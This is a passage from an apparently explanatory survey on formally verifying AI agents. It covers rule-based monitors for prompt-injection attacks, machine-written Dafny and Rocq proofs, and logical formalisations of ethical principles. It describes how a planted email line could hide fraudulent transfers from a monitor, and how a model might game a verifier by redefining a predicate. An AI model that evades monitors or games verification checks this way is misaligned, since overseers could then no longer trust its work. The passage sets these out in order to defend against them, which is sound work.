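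MonPoly, a formally verified version of it, and an independently developed monitor all flagged the same 347 STAC attacks, so the monitoring software did not cause the problem. The problem arises because AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, which turns the rules into total bans. As a result, the rules can't distinguish paying a bill from paying a thief, and a simple list of forbidden words would produce the same verdicts.

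More specific rules helped. In the banking tasks, the rule about moving money flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues then changed it to flag a transfer only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data:

∀p ( Transfer(p) → EarlierKnown(p) )

Here p is a recipient, and EarlierKnown(p) means that p appeared as a payer or payee before the transfer. The new rule flagged 70.0% of attacks and 24.0% of harmless runs. GPT-4o's harmless sample had only 25 runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the change removed 75 false alarms and added none.

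An attacker can also exploit the new rule by sending an email with a line that looks like account data and names the attacker's account as an earlier payee. In a simulation, one such line hid 94% of the transfers that the rule would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by counting a recipient as known only if the name came from the result of a lookup the agent itself had made. The planted line then hid no transfers, and on the original runs the rule flagged the same transfers as before. An attacker who controls the account system could still supply false results.

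A monitor also has to detect attacks in time to stop them. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, it fired only at that call, which is early enough if the monitor can block the call before it runs. The study replayed old logs, so it can't show what the agents would have done after being blocked.

The approval rule can only be tested on logs in which a user can answer the agent. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and found that users gave explicit permission before a database change in 52.5% of them. In STAC, only 0.6% of runs had an approval before the harmful step. But τ-bench contains no labeled attacks, so its logs can't be used to measure how many attacks the approval rule would catch.

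## Experiments on machine-written rules and proofs

A language model drafted Soteria's rules, and people then spent hours completing and correcting them. Models now write proofs as well as rules. A checker can test whether a proof of a fixed specification is valid, so a model can fail 19 times and succeed on the 20th, wasting only computing time. However, no checker can determine whether the specification is the right one. For example, Dafny accepts the postcondition "true" without an error message, even though every method that finishes satisfies it.

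### Proofs for a given specification

DafnyBench is a collection of 782 verified Dafny programs with the assertions and loop invariants removed. A model has to put back enough of them for Dafny to accept each program again. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) connects a model to the verifier in a loop. The model proposes a complete file, Dafny reports what it couldn't prove, and the model tries again with the error messages and notes on its earlier attempts. The paper sets a limit of 20 attempts per program, though the results it describes cover 15.

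With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this method verified 725 of the programs (92.7%), compared with 68.5% in a single attempt. With GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 54.6% to 88.9%, and most of the gains came within five attempts. These programs are public, so the models may have seen some of the missing lines in training.

Breen and colleagues also translated 250 programming competition problems into Dafny. For each problem, the model gets an English description and a formal specification, and has to write both the program and its proof. AxDafny verified 56.4% of the problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. AxDafny verified 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

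A model that only has to make Dafny accept a file may change the specification instead of proving it. AxDafny therefore checks that every original precondition and postcondition is still in the file, and it rejects commands that assume facts or switch off the verifier. These checks can miss a change to a definition that the specification uses. If a model redefined Safe, the approval rule in the earlier Dafny program, so that it was true of every log, the postcondition "ensures Safe(newLog)" would still be there word for word, but Dafny would accept a version of Act that never looked for an approval. AxDafny uses a second language model to look for such changes.

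AxDafny verified programs for 127 easy and medium competition problems, but only 38 of the programs passed the competition's own tests. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications define the correct answer but generally don't limit how long a program may take to find it. Slow translation from Dafny into Python accounts for part of the problem.

In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had models write the specification too. They tested seven open-weight models on 11 problems. The models almost always failed when given only the English description. When they also received the method's signature and Dafny's error messages, Gemma 4 31B succeeded on 10 of the 11 problems (90.91%) and GPT-OSS 120B on 9, though 11 problems are too few to rank the models.

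One problem in Erfan and colleagues' collection is to count the whole numbers x from 0 to L for which ax² + bx + c is divisible by d. A precise postcondition requires the result to equal that count. The postcondition "result ≥ 0" is much easier to prove, but a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. They therefore also ran the verified programs on test cases from uDebug, a site where competitive programmers check their solutions.

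These success rates are recent. In July 2025, Yan, Che and colleagues wrote in *Re:Form* that large commercial models could hardly produce verifiable programs. They trained small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using Dafny's verdict as part of the reward. Tan (2026) takes the same approach in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. The *Re:Form* models had to write specifications for existing code, so their results can't be compared directly with AxDafny's.

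### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project, run with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

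A fuzz test is a short program that passes arbitrary data to a library and waits for something to go wrong. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these tests and inputs smaller than 64 MB. In outline, each proves

∀x ( size(x) < 64 MB → ExitsNormally(x) )

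where exiting normally means that the program ends without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

The project used Rocq, an interactive prover formerly called Coq. Claude searched for the proofs, which an SMT solver would have done itself, and Rocq checked them. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report on the project, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof and a typical proof at about 600,000 lines. Nobody has to read these lines, because Rocq rejects any proof with an invalid step.

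The work also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. In one library, a counter could drop below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory during decompression. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with almost 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, conditions few fuzzers would test. Another bug let a program bypass a restriction on loading files. Claude repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

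The guarantees cover single-threaded programs that include all their libraries and run on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. An error in that model could mean that a proof does not apply to a real machine. The property proved, that a program does not crash, is also weak. A decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the output. Using such a weak property made the scale of the work possible, because "does not crash" means much the same for an image decoder as for an XML parser, so Claude did not have to work out what each library was for.

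In a later, more ambitious project, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system proved that the compiled encryption library of the messaging app Signal matches a specification of its cryptography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. People and AI agents drafted the specification together. The agents then wrote 5.3 million lines of proof in Lean about the library's machine instructions and flagged 1% of the code for people to review.

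Both projects examined compiled code, so they did not have to trust the compiler. A proof about source code depends on more software being correct, as kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* illustrates. It describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib, written in Lean, and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. A second bug could let an attacker disable the program, which no specification had ruled out.

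### Scoring specifications with tests

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, train models to write more informative specifications. One of their examples is a method that returns the largest number in a list a, or −1 if the list is empty. A model might write this postcondition for the result m:

∀k ( 0 ≤ k < |a| → m ≥ a[k] )

Dafny can prove this, but 100 also satisfies it for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, so code that calls the method could not rely on the result being in the list.

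SpecRL runs the method on sample inputs, records the correct outputs, and asks a language model to replace them with plausible wrong ones. A good specification should reject these wrong outputs. For this list, they include 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. The formula above rejects only 3, but adding the requirement that m is in the list makes it reject all three.

During training, half of a specification's possible reward depends on the share of wrong pairs it rejects, and the specification earns this half only if Dafny first verifies the program. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification, a small model learned to write specifications that rejected more of the wrong pairs, but Dafny could verify fewer of its specifications than before training.

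Another of their examples involves a missing direction in a quantified rule. A method searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false in the variable "found". The reference specification in the original dataset was

found → ∃i Match(i)

where Match(i) means that item i has the name. A method that always returns false satisfies this. The formula rejected only two of eight wrong pairs, because in the other six the item was in the list and "found" was false. A model trained to write specifications at least as strong as the reference added the missing direction for the first item only, and rejected five. SpecRL's model wrote "found ↔ ∃i Match(i)" and rejected all eight.

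Overall results are still low. Huang and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter model eight attempts at each of 232 programs it had not trained on. It produced a verifiable specification for 16.81% of the programs and rejected 27.00% of the wrong pairs. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.1 were 22.84% and 26.33%. These programs combine several methods that call each other, so one weak specification can make the whole program unprovable.

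The score measures how closely a specification describes the code, even if the code is wrong. For the version of Act that never looks for an approval, this specification would get full marks:

```dafny
ensures newLog == log + [Irreversible(o)]
```

It rejects every output that the method can't produce but permits every unapproved deletion. Huang and colleagues also have to run each specification on the wrong pairs, so they leave out those that Dafny can't compile, including any with unbounded quantifiers. They could test Safe but not a statement about every possible log.

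### Translating a policy once and each answer several times

Amazon's ARc, which its developers described in 2025, checks a chatbot's answers against a written policy. It translates the policy separately from each question and answer. A language model first turns the policy document into a policy model, made up of variables, each described in English, and logical rules about them. For an airline, one variable might record the hours since booking and another whether the customer may cancel. People can inspect and correct the policy model before anyone uses it.

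When an answer arrives, language models translate it several times into the same variables. An SMT solver checks whether the translations are equivalent, and the system gives a definite verdict only if enough of them agree. The solver then checks whether the answer follows from the policy's rules. Because the policy model already exists, a misleading question can't change the rules the system applies.

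Amazon reported soundness above 99% on its benchmarks, meaning that ARc very rarely approved an invalid answer. A system can keep this figure high by declining to judge difficult cases, so the figure doesn't show how many valid answers ARc could confirm. Repeating the translation only guards against errors in translating the answer, and an error left in the policy model affects every later verdict.

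### A translation with the quantifiers in the wrong order

Suppose a language model has to translate "every irreversible action needs an earlier approval" and puts "there exists" first:

∃j ∀i ∀o ( Irreversible(i, o) → j < i ∧ Approval(j, o) )

The formula now requires a single event to approve every object, although it parses and its paraphrase, "one approval precedes every irreversible action", sounds close to the original. Each approval in the Dafny program names only one object, so an agent that acts on two objects in one run breaks this rule even if it asks about both.

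The swapped rule is stricter than the approval rule. If one event works for every action, then every action has an earlier approval, so any log or program that satisfies the swapped rule also satisfies the original. Dafny can prove the swapped rule for a program that starts each run with a log entry, asks about a single file, deletes it if the user agrees, and stops. It can't do so for the correct version of Act, because the old log might contain an approval for A, the deletion of A and an approval for B. That log satisfies the swapped rule, but deleting B then breaks the rule because neither approval covers both deletions.

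A developer might try to repair the failed proof by no longer requiring the approval to name the right object:

∃j ∀i ∀o ( Irreversible(i, o) → j < i ∧ ∃p Approval(j, p) )

This version lets one approval of anything cover all later actions. The three rules give these results:

| Log | Approval rule | Swapped rule | Swapped rule, any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve A, delete A | true | true | true |
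| approve A, delete A, approve B, delete B | true | false | true |
| approve A, delete A, delete B | false | false | true |
| no entries | true | false | false |

The faulty rule in the last column is the dangerous one. For runs that begin with a log entry, the earlier faulty program that records only that the user has approved something satisfies this rule, so Dafny would accept the two together.

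### Checks on the translation

An SMT solver can compare two translations of the same sentence by looking for a log that satisfies only one of them. For the approval rule and the swapped rule, it would find a log like the one in the second row. If every model mistranslates an ambiguous sentence in the same way, the solver finds no such log and misses the error.

Examples can reveal errors that the translations share, as long as someone who knows the intended rule labels them. Marking the second log acceptable and the third unacceptable exposes both faulty formulas. The choice of examples matters more than their number. A thousand examples that each involve one file would not reveal the mistake, because all three rules give the same answer on every non-empty log about a single object, where any approval that comes before the first deletion also comes before every later deletion.

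Mutation testing deliberately changes a program to check whether its proof then fails. A tester could change Act to accept an approval of any object, then ask Dafny to verify it again. The proof should fail, and it does under the approval rule. It can still succeed under the rule in the last column, which shows that this rule is too weak. The test wouldn't reveal this if the program had contained the same mistake from the start. Removing the program's check altogether would break the proof, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the rule was strong enough.

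IronSpec, a research tool that checks Dafny specifications, also tries stricter versions of a specification. If the program still satisfies one, the original may be weaker than intended. IronSpec's developers reported in 2024 that its methods had helped them find ten specification bugs in six verified systems. For the correct Act and the weak rule, the tool could try the approval rule as a stricter version, and the proof would still succeed. A person then has to decide which version was intended, because programs often do more than anyone requires. For the program that accepts any approval, the stricter proof would fail and IronSpec would give no warning.

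A vacuity test, like the one Moon and Varshney propose for PocketFlow's lists, checks whether a rule ever applies to anything. For the approval rule, the tester proves that the program can produce at least one log with an irreversible action. The test doesn't catch the swapped quantifiers, since a program can perform irreversible actions under either faulty rule.

The remaining check is for people to read the formulas. Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic proof systems, used Claude to write Lean proofs about its protocols. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that displaying each Lean theorem beside its English version made review much easier. The verification also revealed an error in 30 pages of mathematics, where the company had claimed that one protocol had a stronger privacy property than it did.

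Readers can miss a misplaced quantifier, especially in a large project with a lot to read. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and that its developers do not guarantee that all three match. Someone therefore has to check the Lean statements by hand.

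A language model can also review specifications. In Breen and colleagues' competition benchmark, a model flagged 14 of the 250 specifications for errors in meaning, and the team revised all 14, but it is unknown how many faulty specifications the model missed.

Even when a reference specification is correct, a test of equivalence to it can reject other reasonable specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a benchmark in Lean. They judged Claude Code's specifications arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems, but the benchmark's test, which requires equivalence to a hidden reference, accepted 81.3%.

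### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

Several people who work on verification argue that writing the specification has become the harder task. Succinct found that the trusted base (the definitions and statements that people have to check) was harder to write than the proofs, which Claude could produce with little help. Cryptographers already write precise definitions, so other fields may find writing the trusted base even harder. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz similarly says of the new companies that verify software with AI that someone must first define how an application should behave.

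Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes the best experimental evidence, an Anthropic test on 21 known logic bugs. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow, often one that nobody has written down. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code and asked it to find inputs that triggered each bug. In one method, the model tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct and looked for the place where the argument failed. In another, it reviewed the code as an agent.

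| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

The same model, checking the same code, found more than twice as many bugs by informal proof when it was given the rules the code was supposed to follow. This suggests that its main difficulty was working out the rules. However, the researchers supplied exactly the rule that each bug broke, which also showed where to look. A developer who writes specifications before anyone knows about a bug has no such hint. The proofs were also informal, so the experiment didn't measure how hard it would be to turn them into proofs that a checker would accept.

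Writing specifications has long taken a lot of effort. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that two computer scientists can need about 220 hours to write formal specifications for 50 entry-level programs. Amazon devoted a third of its work on its authorization engine to testing, mostly to check that the specification matched the old system. When proofs take less work, writing and checking specifications makes up a larger share of the total, even if specifications are no harder to write than before.

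Proofs can still be the obstacle when the specification is ready. AxDafny received a finished specification for every competition problem but verified only 28% of the hard ones. For the 123 libraries, reusing fuzz tests that programmers had already written eliminated most of the work on specifications.

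## Attempts to write ethical principles in logic

The principle that no action harms any person takes one short formula:

∀a ∀p ¬Harm(a, p)

Here Harm(a, p) means that action a harms person p. Suppose a hospital adds two more rules for its robots: cutting into a person harms them, and everyone with a burst appendix gets an operation, which involves cutting.

- ∀a ∀p ( Cuts(a, p) → Harm(a, p) )
- ∀p ( BurstAppendix(p) → ∃a Cuts(a, p) )

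Ana has a burst appendix. The solver uses a₀ to stand for her operation and derives Cuts(a₀, Ana), then Harm(a₀, Ana). The first formula rules out all harm, so the solver reports unsat. The hospital learns that its rules conflict before any robot follows them. Without the rule about appendixes, the solver can derive from the other two formulas that nobody ever operates on anybody.

But the solver can't determine whether a prescription harms Ben. Harm is an uninterpreted predicate, and neither hospital rule connects it to prescriptions, so the prescription harms Ben in some interpretations and not in others. Adding the no-harm formula as an axiom lets the solver conclude that the prescription is harmless, but only by assuming as a fact that no action harms anyone. The English principle is about what people ought to do, so it stays in force after someone breaks it, whereas the formula becomes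 false.

### When someone has already broken a rule

Safety rules often include a second duty in case someone breaks the first. For example, an agent ought to get approval before deleting a file, and if it deletes one without approval, it ought to tell the owner. European data protection law requires companies to process personal data lawfully and to erase data they have processed unlawfully.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how hard it is to formalize such duties. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, use his example to teach students why ordinary logics of obligation fail:

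1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbors.
2. It ought to be the case that if Jones goes, he tells them beforehand.
3. If he stays at home, he ought not to tell them that he will come.
4. Jones stays at home.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. A good formal version should preserve both features.

Leaving out "ought" fails because the first sentence becomes "Jones goes", which contradicts the fourth. Deontic logic therefore adds an operator O for "it ought to be that". In the simplest version, called standard deontic logic, O p is true if p holds in every ideal world. A world is a complete way things could be, and the logic requires at least one ideal world.

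Let g mean that Jones goes and t that he tells his neighbors. The first sentence is O g and the fourth is ¬g. For the two conditional sentences, one can put O either outside the whole if-then statement or inside it, which gives four combinations. Benzmüller and colleagues had Isabelle, an interactive prover, test all four:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O ¬t | The four sentences contradict each other |
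| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → O t | ¬g → O ¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g → O t | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from 1, and 2 from 4 |

The first row follows the English most closely. Jones goes in every ideal world, and in every ideal world he tells his neighbors if he goes, so he tells them in every ideal world. But he does not in fact go, so by sentence 3 he tells them in no ideal world. These two conclusions contradict each other because there is at least one ideal world.

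The other rows avoid the contradiction by making a sentence vacuously true. If Jones goes in every ideal world, "if he does not go, he does not tell them" is true in all of them because its condition never holds. "If he does not go, he tells them" is true for the same reason, so the formula gives Jones no guidance once he has stayed at home. Similarly, g → O t is true merely because Jones does not go, and so is g → O(he burns down their house).

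### Obligations as statements about worlds

Although O is not part of first-order logic, one can translate it into a quantifier over worlds. Let R(w, v) mean that v is an ideal world from the standpoint of w. Then "Jones ought to go" is true at world w when

∀v ( R(w, v) → Go(v) )

Translated this way, the first row of the table becomes a set of formulas that an SMT solver can take as input. The requirement that every world has an ideal world becomes ∀u ∃v R(u, v). The solver introduces a constant v₀ for an ideal world of Jones's world, derives Tell(v₀) from the first two sentences and ¬Tell(v₀) from the other sentences, and reports unsat.

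The last formula has a "there exists" inside a "for all", and both range over worlds, so a solver could keep generating ideal worlds of ideal worlds forever, but this is avoidable. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) explain in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* that translations of simple modal formulas fall into the guarded fragment, a decidable part of first-order logic in which a relation such as R restricts the quantifiers. Their framework, LogiKEy, defines operators like O inside higher-order logic and passes the resulting problems to existing provers, including SMT solvers.

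Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, used a similar translation to compare four ethical codes for two hospital robots. One robot could end a patient's life support and the other could delay pain medication. The strictest code forbids both actions. The first-order prover Hyper showed in 2.6 seconds that only this code guarantees the best outcome. The guarantee holds only in ideal worlds, where both robots do what they ought to do. Furbach and colleagues also had to specify which outcome is best, so the result gives no reason to prefer that outcome.

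Translation alone doesn't solve Chisholm's puzzle, since it faithfully reproduces the contradiction. A better solution is dyadic deontic logic, in which every obligation has a condition. O(t | g) means that Jones ought to tell his neighbors given that he goes. In Åqvist's system E, one of the logics available in LogiKEy, worlds are ranked from better to worse, and O(t | g) is true if Jones tells his neighbors in all the best worlds where he goes. Suppose the ranking is:

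1. Jones goes and tells them.
2. He stays at home and does not tell them.
3. He stays at home and tells them.
4. He goes without telling them.

In the best world overall, Jones goes. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, and in the best world where he stays at home, he does not. All three duties therefore hold, and they remain consistent even if he stays at home. Swapping the second and third worlds would reverse only the duty that applies when he stays at home, so that duty no longer follows from the others.

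This meaning also translates into first-order logic, with v ⪰ u for "v is at least as good as u":

∀v ( Go(v) ∧ ∀u ( Go(u) → v ⪰ u ) → Tell(v) )

The formula can still be vacuously true. If every world where Jones goes has a better one where he also goes, there is no best world for the formula to apply to, and everything becomes obligatory if he goes, including both telling and not telling.

Dyadic logics also disagree about what Jones ought to do now. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) explains that the logic of José Carmo and Andrew Jones has one kind of obligation for what ought to happen ideally and another for what ought to happen given a violation. In the example, Jones ideally ought to go and tell his neighbors, but given that he is staying at home, he ought not to tell them.

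The logics themselves can contain errors. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) cites a 2017 paper in which Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen found a conflict between some of Carmo and Jones's conditions. It also cites the revised logic that Carmo and Jones published in 2022. Other researchers have tried quite different approaches. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists proposals from 50 years of work, including obligations that change over time, and adds one that treats obligations as constraints in a logic program.

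### Principles about all maxims and all purposes

Under Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law, people should act only on maxims that they could also will as universal laws, so the formula covers every maxim. A maxim is a principle such as "when short of money, falsely promise to repay a loan to get some easy money". If everyone acted on this maxim, lenders would stop lending and the false promise would no longer work.

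Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, represents a maxim by its circumstances C, act A and goal G. Each of these is a predicate on worlds, so "for all maxims" quantifies over predicates and requires higher-order logic. Singh used Isabelle, though Dafny can also quantify over predicates. The formalization adds about 100 lines to an existing version of Carmo and Jones's logic:

- A person wills a maxim if they do A in every world where C holds.
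- The maxim is effective for that person if G holds exactly when they will it.
- It is not universalizable if everyone's willing it would make it ineffective.
- Every well-formed maxim that is not universalizable is prohibited.

The last statement is an axiom. Singh used Nitpick, Isabelle's model finder, to confirm that it did not already follow from the logic and that adding it caused no contradiction. Singh then tested the system on eight properties that a Kantian theory should have, for example that obligations never contradict each other. Singh's version passed all eight tests, Moshe Kroy's earlier formalization passed two, and the plain logic passed none. Singh chose the tests and used them while developing the system, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than a perfect score on independent tests would be.

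Singh also presents proofs that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. In the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's explanation, a lie works only if someone believes it, and nobody would if everyone told it. A joke can be funny even if nobody believes it.

But the printed proof about lying doesn't use this reasoning. It lists the facts that it relies on, and they include neither the assumption about trust nor the assumption that the maxim involves lying. The problem comes from the definition of a well-formed maxim, which is supposed to exclude maxims like "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". For this, the circumstances must not already include the act:

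¬∀w ( C(w) → A(w) )

The printed definition instead has the negation inside the quantifier:

∀w ¬( C(w) → A(w) )

The correct version requires at least one world where the circumstances hold and the person does not do the act, but the printed version requires this of every world. Nobody in those worlds can will the maxim, so "if everyone wills it, it becomes ineffective" is vacuously true. The axiom therefore prohibits every maxim that is well-formed in this sense, including the one about jokes. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the assumptions of the proof about jokes contradict the axiom, and anything follows from the two together. Nitpick's check of the axioms couldn't reveal this, but a search for a world that satisfies all the assumptions of each theorem would have.

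This error is easy to fix, but two other problems are harder. The first is deciding how to describe an action as a maxim. Singh notes that "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" passes Kant's test because hardly anyone has that name. To exclude it, someone has to decide which circumstances are morally relevant. The second is translating real situations into maxims, which Singh leaves to future work.

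Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency is even more ambitious. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to avoid contradicting themselves, accept that every such agent has a right to freedom and well-being. In outline, he reasoned that when I act for a purpose, I consider that purpose good. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must consider them good too and claim a right to them. The same reasoning applies to every other agent.

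*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) encodes this argument in Isabelle, again using Carmo and Jones's logic. It extends that logic with quantifiers over purposes and properties, and a way to represent words like "I", whose meaning depends on the speaker. It defines a right as an obligation on everyone else not to interfere. Isabelle checks the whole proof in less than a second.

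The work also uncovered premises that Gewirth's argument needs but does not state. One is that if something is necessarily good from an agent's own standpoint, the agent ought to pursue it where possible. Another strengthens Kant's "ought implies can" to "if something ought to happen, it ought to be possible". The machine-checked proof doesn't make either premise more plausible, but it lets critics of the argument identify exactly which premise they reject. The first is an obvious candidate because it turns a judgment about what is good into an obligation.

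Fuenmayor and Benzmüller confirmed that their axioms were consistent by using Nitpick to find an interpretation that satisfies them, with one individual and two worlds. But an interpretation with only one person is a poor test of a theory about rights against other people, and one with several agents would be more reassuring.

The mathematician András Kornai has proposed building Gewirth's principle into advanced AI to protect human rights. The system would have to recognize humans as agents who act for purposes, which the formalization treats as an assumption about a predicate.

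### Exceptions and side effects

Most ethical rules have exceptions. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives the example that if Fido is a dog, you ought not to kill him, but if he is a dog attacking a child, you ought to. If these rules are written as plain if-then statements, killing Fido is both forbidden and required when he attacks a child, because both conditions hold. A default rule applies only when nothing blocks it, so the more specific rule can take precedence, though someone still has to write the exception.

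In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) try to avoid writing exceptions to ethical principles. Their C program gives each ethical property a priority and compares two actions at the highest priority where they differ. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth violates protection of life (priority 100) and lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program chooses to lie without any rule about when lying is acceptable. If both actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program reports that it can't decide.

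Because the scheme is easy to inspect, its faults are easy to find. It records whether an action violates each property, but not how severely. Suppose one action endangers one person and involves a lie, and another endangers a thousand people but is honest. Both violate protection of life, so if they are otherwise alike, truthfulness decides and the program selects the action that endangers the thousand. The program also treats non-discrimination as a hard rule that overrides all priorities, but does not treat protection of life as a hard rule. It would therefore rank an action that endangers a life above a discriminatory one that endangers nobody. Drechsler and Plump present these settings as illustrations and suggest that later versions might use partial orders or weights. They also emphasize that the program does not understand what "truth" or "privacy" means, and that its choice will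 be wrong if the software describing the situation misclassifies manipulation as honest persuasion.

They also propose checking sequences of actions. Their authorization formula requires the variable "authorized" to be true whenever a dangerous action happens. This resembles the approval rule but does not mention an object, so one approval covers everything unless the code that sets the variable tracks objects.

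The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, deals with good actions that have bad side effects. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalized it in a first-order modal logic with operators for belief, intention and obligation. Roughly, an action is acceptable under four conditions:

- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than some threshold.
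- The agent intends a good effect and no bad one.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

The last condition contains two quantifiers over effects:

∀b ∀g ( Bad(b) ∧ Good(g) → ¬Means(b, g) )

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their formalization of the doctrine of double effect on trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill several people. Under the doctrine, diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person can be acceptable, because that death does nothing to save the others, but pushing someone in front of the trolley is not, because the collision stops it. A prover can check such cases if it is given a list of effects, a value for each effect, the causal links between them and a description of what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also describe how to build an agent that follows the doctrine and how to add the check to an existing system.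 However, there is no agreed formula for what it means for a neural network to intend something.

Robot controllers avoid this difficulty by working with predicted outcomes. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield studied a controller that simulates the results of a robot's possible actions and selects the most ethical action under a fixed ranking. They verified the selection step with a model checker, a program that explores all states of a finite model. Drechsler and Plump describe related work by Dennis and colleagues, who proved that an agent always selects the most ethical plan available under a given policy. Neither proof would help if the simulation wrongly predicted that a person would stop before reaching a hole, or if all available plans were bad.

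Drechsler and Plump also describe a 2026 study in which Ghosh and Smith classify a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and check its behavior as the situation changes.

### Testing fairness on real systems

Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, applied deontic logic to COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and to a system that predicts whether loan applications will be approved. Their logic combines the obligation operator O with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", so it can express an obligation to remain fair over time. One property forbids a system from using sensitive features, such as gender, in its predictions. They used a theorem prover to check the properties against facts taken from the systems' data and predictions. Both systems failed some of the fairness and non-discrimination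 properties but satisfied others.

This is more informative than a proof about an imaginary robot, but the verdicts depend on how fairness is defined. At any single moment, O works as it does in standard deontic logic, so the logic still can't handle Chisholm's sentences if all four refer to the same time.

COMPAS is also the best-known case in which reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a system flags 80% of those who reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, it flags 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who will not reoffend (20%). In the second, it flags 20 people, including 4 of the 80 who will not reoffend (5%). People who will not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair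 Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that such conflicts are unavoidable when the groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect. An SMT solver can derive the conflict from the arithmetic, but people have to decide which definition to give up.

The word "harm" leads to similar disagreements. In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) considers a hospital that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with a severe injury. Suppose each moderate injury counts as 3 units of harm and the severe one as 10. Treating the five leaves 10 units, all borne by one person. Treating the one leaves 15, but nobody suffers more than 3. The hospital should treat the five if the rule is "minimize total harm" and the one if the rule is "minimize the worst harm to anyone." A solver can prove that a triage program follows either rule.

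### Guarantees about the whole world

Some researchers want much broader guarantees than these. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining three components. A world model describes how an AI system affects the world outside it, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. In its simplest form, the claim to prove is

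∀x ( CanFollow(x, system) → Acceptable(x) )

where x is a possible future in the world model. Because real systems are uncertain, the guarantee may instead be a limit on the probability of an unacceptable future. The verifier plays the same role as in a Dafny proof. The difference is in the range of x, which for Act covers logs and here covers whatever the AI system could bring about.

Andrew Dickson objected to this kind of ambition in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that a proof is about symbols, and its conclusion applies to the world only as far as the model does. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, he doubted that anyone could build a good enough model, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, predicting what would happen to a particular person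 or city would require measurements of its current state that nobody can make. He also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

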